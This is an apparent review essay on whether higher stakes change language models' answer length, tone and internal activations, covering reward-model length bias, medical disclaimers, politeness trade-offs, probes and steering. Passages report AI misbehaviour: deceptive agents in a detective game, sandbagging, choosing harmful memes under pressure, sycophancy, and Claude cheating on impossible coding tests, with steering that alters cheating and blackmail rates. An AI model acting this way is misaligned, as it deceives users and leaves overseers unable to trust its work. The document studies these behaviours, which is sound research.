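| Database queries | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Using software tools | 41.5 | 50.8 |
| Describing data in words | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 10.3 |

Shorter responses were associated with better results on five of the six tasks. Laban and colleagues suggest that long responses contain more assumptions, which confuse the model later in the conversation. But failure could also have made the responses longer. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, and each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, so failed conversations had more time to accumulate long attempts.

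A long answer also has more chances to contain an error. If each factual claim has a 98 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims is entirely correct with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 per cent for 10 claims and 55 per cent for 30. The model is equally reliable about each fact in both cases, and the longer answer gives the reader, on average, three times as many true statements. So even if longer answers are more likely to contain an error, this need not mean that the model was less confident.

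### How training rewards length

Because human raters tend to prefer longer responses, training can lengthen answers without changing a model's priorities. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people described in a survey what they valued in an AI's responses, and rated responses in conversation. Length had the most weight in their ratings, although the survey never mentioned it. In written comments, 24 per cent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7 per cent for a shorter one.

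Models that act as judges can also prefer longer answers. *AudioJudge* (2025) took pairs of spoken answers with equal ratings and found that every audio model it tested favoured the longer one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, answers grew longer during training against checklists. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with whether answers satisfied items that required something to be absent. A model can add a required warning by writing more, but the extra length doesn't help it leave out a false claim.

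If a habit explains why the nurse gets a longer answer than the student, it must depend on something that differs between the two prompts, since a habit of writing long answers to everything would affect both. Training on medical conversations could create such a habit if raters or checklists rewarded warnings whenever a patient appeared. The model would then write more when a prompt mentioned a patient, even if it gave no weight to how much harm a mistake could do.

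The preference for length isn't universal, though. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which responses people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. *One Bias After Another* (2026) had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. DeBERTa, the oldest design, chose the correct solution 49.5 per cent of the time when that solution was concise and 83.7 per cent when it was verbose. The other four chose the correct solution less often when it was verbose, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points.

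The researchers then corrected for length. For one of the four newer models, accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent, close to its 81.9 per cent on concise ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46 per cent on both, so its earlier success had come from preferring long solutions. Reward models can therefore favour either long or short answers, and we can't assume that a newer assistant has learned to write more.

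### Separating length from what accompanies it

If high stakes make an answer both longer and more cautious, researchers need to check whether the extra length alone explains the caution. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *BIASTRACE*, faced a similar problem with social stereotypes. They asked two models questions about people from different social groups, many of which didn't contain enough information to answer. They counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched a stereotype. Another model then labelled reasoning as "overthinking" if it contained repeated second-guessing or kept returning to the same options.

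Overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer among the behaviours they labelled, but the reasoning with this label was also much longer, averaging 885 tokens compared with 378 for the rest. The researchers therefore added length to their regression. In simplified form,

log odds of a biased answer = *b* + *c*O + *d* log L

where O is 1 if the reasoning has the label and 0 if it doesn't, and L is its length. The coefficient *c* compares reasoning of equal length with and without the label. Without length in the regression, overthinking multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 8. With length included, it multiplied them by 2.47. Much of the apparent effect therefore overlapped with length, but some remained. (These figures apply to the plainer of two prompts. The effect was much larger when the prompt warned the models about bias.)

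Ramineni and colleagues also predicted the label from length and found that the unexplained part was still related to bias, with an odds ratio of 2.41. This adds little to the first result, because the two methods would give the same coefficient in an ordinary linear regression. The study is about written reasoning, but the method would also work for visible answers. For the drug question, O could record whether the model withheld an unsafe "yes".

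Adjusting for length has its own problems. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. From concise to detailed, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters in one model and from 820 to 2,520 in the other. Scores rose with length, probably because a longer answer has more chances to meet the marking criteria. This differs from the results for most of the tasks used by Laban and colleagues. The researchers used the relationship between length and score to adjust the results of ten models. They acknowledge that they had measured it in only two of the ten, and that asking for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

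Adjusting for length can also remove the effect that a researcher wants to find. If concern for the patient leads a model to ask about kidney function, the question makes the answer longer, so comparing only answers of equal length would hide part of that concern. It is safer to report the effect of stakes both with and without the adjustment, and to check what the extra words contribute.

### What else changes the length

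Many other features of a conversation affect length, and any of them could differ between a low-stakes prompt and a high-stakes one:

- *Format instructions.* A request for detail can triple the length of an answer, as in the clinical scenarios. Asking for brevity doesn't guarantee it, because the models in *The Illusion of Progress* often ignored such requests.
- *Question type.* Correct programs in the study by Laban and colleagues averaged 668 characters when the model received the whole task at once, while correct database queries averaged 113.
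- *Conversation history.* When the same models received the task in pieces, their correct programs averaged 850 characters.
- *Politeness.* *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) found that impolite prompts to GPT-4 added more than 14 tokens to the answer on average. A prompt written in the voice of a hurried nurse might leave out "please".
- *Language.* The same content can take more tokens in one language than in another, so an experimenter should compare answers within one language.
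- *System prompt and model version.* Developers can give a model standing instructions that users don't see, including instructions about length, and an update can change its habits.

### Length when the stakes change

There is little direct evidence on whether higher stakes make visible answers longer. In an informal test of ChatGPT in December 2023, answers were 11 per cent longer than usual when the user offered a $200 tip, 6 per cent longer for $20 and 2 per cent shorter when the user said there would be no tip, according to Search Engine Journal. But Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reports that each average came from only five responses. If the length of individual responses had a standard deviation of a quarter of the average, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 16 per cent, so an 11 per cent difference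 could easily be chance.

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Ten models played investors who earned points by posting internet memes, some of them harmful. In the high-pressure version, a model could continue only if it reached a financial target. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 15 percentage points. But their descriptions of how they understood the situation grew by an average of only 14 characters, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

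The content of that text did change. When GPT-5.1 chose a harmful meme under low pressure, it always mentioned some harm or risk first. Under high pressure, it did so in only 43 per cent of cases. The models had to fill in a fixed set of fields, which may have kept the length steadier than in an ordinary reply.

In Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, by contrast, an exhortation made the incident reports longer, but a prize that the models ranked highly did not reliably do so. The length of an answer can therefore change without any detectable influence from the model's priorities, and it may not change even when the model's choices do.

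An experiment on the drug question would therefore need a third prompt, from a nurse who is only curious and has no patient waiting. Suppose the model answers the quiz version in 150 words, the curious nurse in 240, and the nurse with a patient waiting in 270. If the 90 words added for the curious nurse are standard warnings that also appear in the high-stakes answer, those warnings can't be a response to the higher stakes. The stakes could then explain only 30 of the 120 words that the high-stakes answer adds to the quiz answer.

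A small difference like this is also harder to measure. If answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 80 words, about 7 answers to each prompt would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 120 words, but a difference of 30 words would require about 112 answers to each. Even after detecting a difference, the experimenter would have to read the extra words, because in 30 words a model could ask about the patient's kidneys before approving the dose, or stress the importance of patient safety and approve the dose anyway.

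## The tone of the answer

The answer to the nurse was both longer and graver than the quiz answer. *Tone* is the manner of an answer, including its hedging, warmth, urgency, formality and emotional wording. Readers notice tone at once, and a model that warns the nurse gravely seems to take the patient seriously. But tone has no natural unit, unlike time or length, so researchers must decide what counts as grave or cautious before they can test whether the stakes change the tone.

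### Word lists, human raters and model judges

The simplest method is to have a program count phrases from a list, such as "perhaps" for hedging or "I can't recommend" for refusal. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but the program ignores context. It would count "I can't recommend this pharmacist highly enough" as a refusal. Human raters understand the context but often disagree with each other. Language models can rate thousands of answers, but they may have the same tendencies and miss the same things as the models they judge, and some give higher ratings to long answers.

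In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) compared all three methods. Each of 25 models answered 20 everyday requests five times, giving 2,500 answers. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The ratings covered five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse) and verbosity, which here also included unrequested disclaimers and offers of help.

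People and model judges agreed moderately about how the models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. Noise in the human ratings explains part of the shortfall, since it would have limited even a perfect measure to a correlation of between about 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the trait. Raters agreed only modestly about individual answers, so their judgements became useful only when Contreras averaged many of them for each model. The word counts varied much more in quality:

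| What the program counted | Trait it should reflect | Correlation with people's ratings | Correlation with judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Disclaimers | Verbosity | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Exclamation marks | Responsiveness | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Refusal phrases | Guardedness | −0.42 | 0.05 |

Contreras discarded the list of refusal phrases because models that used more of them seemed less guarded to people. A researcher who used the list in an experiment on stakes might have reported that models grew more cautious when readers thought they grew less so. The judges' ratings of verbosity were close to a plain word count.

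Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor substitute for people's ratings of their behaviour. Contreras gave each model 300 questionnaire items about its own behaviour, 30 times, and found the five traits in the patterns of their answers. The self-descriptions were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, although people rated this trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it as far more guarded. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but with only 25 models that could be chance.

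The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness matched the model judges' ratings much better than they matched people's ratings (0.53 compared with 0.18). Agreement between a model's self-description and a model judge is therefore weak evidence that people would agree too. The study compares models with each other at one level of stakes, so it can't show whether any of them changes its tone when the stakes rise. All these measures also cover only the text, and a model can write calmly while an internal concept such as desperation is active.

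### Warnings in medical answers

In one study, models that interpreted medical images gave disclaimers more often when more was at stake, that is, when the image showed something dangerous. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, and counted statements that the model was not a medical professional. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, included such a statement in 34 per cent of its answers about mammograms, but in 52 per cent when the mammogram was highly suspicious.

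The written questions showed no such pattern. Disclaimers appeared in 12.6 per cent of answers about mental health but only 4.8 per cent of answers about emergencies. They appeared in 2.5 per cent of answers about drug safety and interactions, the category closest to the nurse's question. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may have concentrated on emotionally sensitive topics.

The model's version affected the disclaimer rate more than the severity of the case did. Across all written questions, the rate fell from 26.3 per cent in 2022, when the only model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97 per cent in 2025. For mammograms, three versions of GPT-4o released in May, August and November 2024 had rates of 11.7, 1.7 and 0 per cent. A researcher who sent low-stakes prompts to the May version and high-stakes prompts to the November version would have seen disclaimers disappear as the stakes rose.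 The count excluded advice to see a doctor, so the decline doesn't show that models stopped giving warnings altogether.

Tone also depends on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) presents 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, from a clinician, a caregiver and the person with the symptoms. Many of the 41 models answered clinicians much as a colleague would in a consultation, but gave lay users simplified, hedged advice. The illness was equally serious in each version, so the difference can't come from the stakes. The clinician versions were clipped notes and the patient versions were casual and misspelled, so the person's role may not explain all of the difference either.

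This complicates the comparison between the nurse and the quiz. A model might warn the nurse more because a patient is waiting, but less because nurses are trained. If these effects cancelled out, the tone would be the same in both cases even though the stakes had affected it.

### Agents with permission to deceive

Some researchers have looked for signs of deception in tone. For *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran a detective game at an Italian science festival. Players questioned two AI agents about an incident such as an offensive email, then decided which one to shut off. Both agents were GPT-4.1, but one was told to tell the truth and the other was allowed to lie. The table gives averages over about 1,130 answers from each role.

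| Feature | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The deceptive agents wrote slightly shorter answers, hedged more and asked about three times as many questions. A simple statistical model that combined these three features with the use of ellipses was right 75.6 per cent of the time. Players found the deceptive agent in 56.6 per cent of the 415 completed games. They mostly tested the agents' stories, for example by asking both the same question, but this didn't help them.

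The signal is much weaker in a single answer. If the two agents are equally likely to have written it, a hedge raises the probability that it came from the deceptive one from 50 to 64 per cent, and the absence of a hedge lowers it to 46. The program also matched hedges inside longer words, so it would count the Italian word "compenso" (a fee) as a hedge because it contains "penso" (I think).

The instructions could explain much of the difference. The deceptive agent had instructions to "divert" when the player asked about the crime, and asking a question in return is an obvious way to do that. The truthful agent had instructions to explain anything it left out, which would make its answers longer. A model that deceived someone without such instructions might sound quite different. The results also come from one model, one language and three stories. Both agents were told that their survival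 depended on the player's decision, so the game doesn't test the effect of stakes.

There is some direct evidence that instructed and uninstructed deception differ. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B and found that their internal patterns overlapped only partly. Detectors trained on instructed deception could often distinguish uninstructed deception from honesty, but less well than detectors trained on uninstructed cases. When they also had to classify the type of deception, they correctly labelled only 16 per cent of the uninstructed fabrications. The detectors used the model's internal numbers rather than its tone, but the result is a reason not to assume that the signs from the detective game would appear elsewhere.

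Hedging is an especially ambiguous sign. An agent with something to hide may hedge to avoid a direct answer, but an honest model should also hedge when the safe dose depends on kidney function and the nurse hasn't mentioned it.

### Weighing information against kindness

The best case for learning about priorities from tone comes from research that puts two goals in conflict and measures how a model balances them. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on something they have made, such as a cake. The prompt gives the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses what the speaker would say from four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The choice reveals little if the cake deserves five stars, because the honest answer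 is also kind, but honesty and kindness conflict if it deserves one.

Murthy and colleagues interpreted the choices with a theory that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. In this theory, the probability of choosing phrase *u* when the true rating is *s* is

P(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α · [*w*₁ · information + *w*₂ · kindness + *w*₃ · appearance])

Information is the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears the phrase would guess the true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener would infer, assuming that people feel better the more stars they think they have earned. Appearance measures how well the phrase makes the speaker seem to have a particular balance, φ, of honesty and kindness, where φ runs from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set the importance of each goal, and α measures how consistently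 the speaker picks the phrase with the highest total.

In an example with invented numbers, a cake deserves one star and the speaker can call it "terrible" or "not amazing". A listener who hears "terrible" has an 80 per cent chance of guessing the true rating and expects 1.2 stars on average. One who hears "not amazing" has a 20 per cent chance and expects 2.5 stars. If appearance has no weight and α is 3, a speaker with weights of 0.8 on information and 0.2 on kindness says "terrible" 93 per cent of the time. If those two weights are swapped, the speaker says it 9 per cent of the time. Murthy and colleagues instead started from the choices, counting those a model made at each rating and estimating the weights that best explained them.

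The appearance term helps distinguish a speaker who spares the listener's feelings from one who mainly wants to look kind. Murthy and colleagues proposed that *sycophancy*, or pleasing users at the expense of the truth, would show up as a high weight on appearance, a low φ, and low weights on information and actual kindness. When they told models to make the other person feel good rather than inform them, all three model families they tested made choices that fitted this pattern.

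People's φ was 0.49 when they aimed to be informative and 0.37 when they aimed to be kind, while the models' φ moved much further in both directions under similar instructions. In a plain-language account of the work, *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy and Qian (2025) say that simple prompts can easily change the models' values drastically. The weights therefore describe how a model behaves under a given prompt and may not reveal a priority that persists across prompts.

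Without instructions about goals, the models leaned towards information. Versions that reasoned before answering leaned further that way, with a φ about 0.2 higher. Reasoning may not be the cause, because OpenAI's and Google's reasoning versions were different models from the ones without reasoning.

The researchers also tracked the weights while training two small models, Qwen and Llama, on human or synthetic feedback. The weights changed mostly in the first quarter of training. Feedback chosen for truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on information, while feedback that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen kept a higher weight on information than Llama whichever feedback it received, so the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback.

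The estimated weights had half the average squared error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 compared with 0.06) on choices held back from the fitting. That shows the weights carry information, but a different theory might fit just as well. The method also depends on a short list of phrases. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that theories of this kind mostly explain choices among a few fixed options, whereas people have many ways to be polite in their own words. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend the method to free text but ran into technical problems.

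The study didn't vary the stakes, but its method could be used to test their effect. A nurse might ask for an opinion on a dosing plan that deserves one star, and the prompt could describe the plan as either a classroom exercise or one that a patient will receive. If the weight on information rose in the second case, that would be better evidence that the model's priorities had changed than a more serious tone would be. The researchers would need to check how the model interprets each phrase in both versions, since "not amazing" might convey a worse opinion of a real plan than of an exercise.

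A kinder tone can even leave the patient worse off. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models to be warmer, using instructions to add empathy and reassurance while preserving every factual detail. According to the review of the field in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where errors had consequences. The models also endorsed false beliefs more often, particularly when the user sounded sad, even though their scores on standard tests held up. A worried relative might therefore get a gentler answer that is more likely to be wrong.

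### Tone in real conversations

Experiments use invented prompts, which a model may recognise as a test. Records of real use avoid this problem. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users asked three Claude models for something subjective, such as advice about a job. A model labelled each conversation with the values that Claude's responses expressed, such as warmth or accuracy, from a list of 339. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them on four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution (a polished, confident result).

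Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest and most deferential of the three models, while Opus 4.7 was the most cautious and often warned users about risks they hadn't asked about. They were 0.38 standard deviations apart on the axis from deference to caution. If the scores follow bell curves, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61 per cent of the time. Across languages, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic doesn't know what causes these differences, but suggests that the amount and type of training text in each language may contribute.

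After the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, the four axes captured about 15 per cent of the remaining variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. The team checked the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias between languages.

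These data can't isolate the effect of stakes, because nobody assigned the stakes at random. Suppose Claude is cautious in 60 per cent of medical conversations and 20 per cent of cooking conversations, whatever the stakes. If 80 per cent of high-stakes conversations and 20 per cent of low-stakes ones are medical, and the rest are about cooking, Claude will be cautious in 52 per cent of high-stakes conversations and 28 per cent of low-stakes ones. High stakes would appear to raise the rate of caution by 24 percentage points, although they have no effect in this example.

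Adjusting for topic would solve the problem in this example, but users with serious problems may also write differently, choose a more capable model or give more detail. The researchers would need to know how serious each conversation was, and they often couldn't tell from the text whether a patient was waiting. Adjusting for the user's own values could even hide part of the effect, since a user with more at stake may ask for caution.

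A value expressed in a reply isn't necessarily the model's top priority, because a reply can be both warm and rigorous when the two don't conflict. So in a separate test, Anthropic took more than 3,000 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and wrote scenarios in which pairs of them conflicted. These scenarios are less natural than real conversations, but they make it hard for a model to satisfy both values.

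### Moral language and habitual phrases

Models use the language of moral duty very widely, so even if the nurse's answer speaks of a duty to protect human life, the patient's safety may not have decided it. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas and had other models classify the answers by Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following rules, to applying universal principles. Most adults are thought to reason at around stage 4, but 86 per cent of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6.

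The level hardly changed with the stakes. Answers averaged 5.61 for the trolley problem, in which people die, and 5.40 for a broken promise. Scores this close to the top of the scale have little room to rise, so a small effect of stakes could be hidden. Still, if a model uses lofty moral language for almost every dilemma, we can't learn much from it about a particular answer.

Kasat and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. As evidence, they report that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage of Kohlberg's scale of moral development. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, and people at different stages can make the same choice. For most models, the justifications and choices broadly agreed. The researchers also acknowledge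 that the highest stages resemble what developers reward, so high scores may partly reflect the choice of scale. A safer conclusion is that models are trained to use moral language as a *register*, a style suited to a type of occasion, which can accompany good or bad reasoning.

Some habits of wording have no connection with values. In *Verbal Tics*, Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI found that the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had rewarded metaphors about such creatures. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of the word. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of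 ChatGPT's other responses.

The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality, although the reward applied only to that personality. As mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

Nobody would conclude from this that GPT-5.5 cares about goblins. But when a model adds "please confirm with a pharmacist" out of habit, the habit is harder to recognise because the advice is usually appropriate. It would be easiest to spot where the advice makes no sense, such as in a reply to a pharmacist.

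## Measurements inside the model

Some researchers measure the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes, because its wording may only reflect habit. These measurements can show whether the model has detected that a patient is at risk, even if its wording doesn't change, but showing that the risk determines the answer is harder.

### How probes and steering work

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. Many concepts correspond at least roughly to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers.

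If a model had only two activations per token, their averages might be (4, 3) over many high-stakes prompts and (1, −1) over many low-stakes ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (3, 4), an arrow that points from low stakes to high stakes. The arrow has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1.

To find how far a new state lies along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. This is called a projection. For the state (2, 1) it is

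0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0

The two averages project to 4.8 and −0.2. A classifier with its cut-off halfway between them, at 2.3, would label the new prompt low-stakes. Such a classifier is an *activation probe*. In practice, researchers often let software adjust the direction until it separates a set of labelled examples as well as possible.

*Steering* changes the state instead of reading it. Adding twice the direction turns (2, 1) into (3.2, 2.6), which has a projection of 4.0, well above the cut-off. The model continues from the altered state, and researchers see how its answer changes. They can also remove the concept by subtracting 2.0 times the direction from (2, 1), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of zero.

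A probe does not measure differences at right angles to its direction. The states (2, 1) and (6, −2) are very different, but both have a projection of 2.0.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built probes from eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. The probes told positive tweets from negative ones with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. They then removed those directions and asked the models themselves to classify the tweets. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions, with the activations changed by the same amount. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which could be chance. The models may have relied on the same information stored in other directions, but probe accuracy alone would have exaggerated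 how much these eight mattered.

### Detecting high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

To train the probe, the researchers had GPT-4o write pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message that someone might send in each. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to stop a chemical plant from dumping waste in the sea, and a teacher asks how to revive pupils' interest in composting. The researchers asked for the same anxious tone in both messages, so the probe could not separate them by tone alone. The full set had about 8,000 messages in four languages.

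The researchers tested the probes on six other collections, including doctors' reports, conversations with chatbots and social media posts about mental health. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes text at random, the best-studied probe scored the high-stakes one higher 91.6 per cent of the time on average. It did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that classified the text directly. The probe needed roughly a million times less computation, because Llama produces the activations anyway when it answers. Llama did better than the probe when the researchers asked it to judge the texts, although the paper gives its score as 92.9 per cent in one place and 97.0 per cent in another.

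Because a probe takes little compute, it can act as a first filter. Running one text classifier on only the 40 per cent of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them. The probe is less suitable for raising alarms by itself. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of low-stakes texts, it caught 43 per cent of high-stakes texts, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. If 100 of every 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99.

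Some of the probe's errors came from single words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". In the training data, a classifier based only on which words appeared was right 88.9 per cent of the time. But a similar classifier did much worse than the probe on the six test collections, so the probe must have picked up more than vocabulary.

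The labels have limits too. GPT-4o assigned them, and the researchers dropped the cases it found ambiguous, which made the test easier. When members of the team labelled a sample, they agreed with GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time and with each other 78 per cent.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would show only that the model's activations differ between serious and trivial situations. The activations could indicate that the nurse's patient is in danger, and the model could still approve the dose.

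### Stakes and deception

In an appendix, McKenzie and colleagues examined whether Llama deceived people more when the stakes were higher. They compared GPT-4o's stakes scores, rather than the probe's, with Llama's deception in several existing sets of prompts.

The relationship between deception and the stakes differed from one set to another. Deception rose with the stakes in a set called AI Liar and in tests of *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately performs badly. It showed no clear trend in a role-playing set or in MASK, which pressures models to lie. It fell in a set where an auditor asks about a possible breach of the rules, and Llama was apparently more likely to admit a breach when it was more serious. This resembles the tendency in *ContextAdapt* to disclose more as the consequences grow.

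MASK also shows how easily stakes can be confused with something else. Prompts that put more pressure on the model received higher stakes scores, but the model did not clearly lie more when the scores were higher. The researchers call the overall relationship "very unclear", and because it was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, a high stakes score alone could not predict whether the model would answer honestly.

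### Adding and subtracting a high-stakes direction

Steering can test whether a stakes direction affects the answer. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, a study of advice on matters such as leaving a partner, quitting a job or investing an inheritance. They averaged the model's activations separately over 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts and took the difference between the two averages, as in the two-number example. They then added or subtracted 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that difference while the model wrote.

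Cahyono and Subramanian report that adding the direction to low-stakes prompts made the answers more cautious, with more disclaimers and words such as "carefully". Subtracting it from high-stakes prompts made the answers more confident and directive. Larger changes had larger effects.

The study's own examples are less convincing. When asked whether a short walk or some stretching would be better, the unsteered model compared the benefits of each. With the direction added, it told the user to consider their long-term financial goals before buying a laptop, which is cautious but doesn't answer the question. Many of the study's life decisions involve money, so the direction may represent money as well as stakes.

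The example of subtraction shows the opposite of the expected effect. The unsteered answer told the user to leave an abusive partner, although the heading above it is about giving up a job to become an artist. The steered answer began "Choose preference based on preference and circumstances", which is barely grammatical and much less directive than the unsteered one.

The study gives no counts or ratings of the steered answers and doesn't compare the direction with random directions of the same size. It suggests that something related to high-stakes prompts can change a small model's wording, but it provides little evidence of what the model would decide. For the drug question, a more useful experiment would steer the model while the nurse demands a bare yes or no, and count how often the model avoids giving the unsafe "yes".

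### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A much larger Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), looked for emotions instead of stakes. It started with 171 words such as "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character feeling that emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average over all the emotions to leave only what distinguished that one. Finally, they removed the main patterns of variation found in unemotional conversations, which left one *emotion vector* for each word.

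To check that the vectors responded to meaning, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user has taken a dose of Tylenol (a brand of paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

Another version is closer to the nurse's question. The user has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, says they feel great and the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The early layers, which mostly reflect the words themselves, showed no systematic difference between the two doses. In the later layers, "terrified" was more active for 8,000 milligrams. The numeral alone therefore can't easily explain the change, and neither can the user's cheerful mood, which is the same in both versions. Few other experiments raise the danger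 while changing so little of the prompt. But the result shows that Claude represents the danger internally, which a model could do whatever its priorities.

The researchers next examined whether the vectors affect choices. They took 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between the two in every pair. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rank low (−0.74).

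The researchers then steered the model with each of 35 vectors while it read half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, Claude would then choose the activity over one it had previously liked equally 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent of the time with "hostile". Vectors that tracked Claude's preferences more closely without steering also tended to change them more when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors.

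This is good evidence that the vectors, or something closely tied to them, influence what Claude chooses. It is less clear how. The researchers altered the activations while Claude was reading an option, so they may have changed what the option seemed to involve rather than how much Claude valued it.

### Cheating in a composed tone

The finding most relevant to tone comes from programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the research, describes a task to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Claude first wrote a correct solution, but it was too slow. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked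 when Claude considered cheating and fell once the tests passed.

Steering showed that the "desperate" and "calm" vectors affect Claude's behavior. On a set of similar tasks, adding "desperate" made Claude cheat more often and adding "calm" made it cheat less often. Both vectors also changed the rate of blackmail in Anthropic's agent scenarios.

Subtracting "calm" also increased cheating. Claude's reasoning then contained outbursts in capital letters, questions about whether it was supposed to cheat, and celebrations when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was methodical and showed no sign of emotion.

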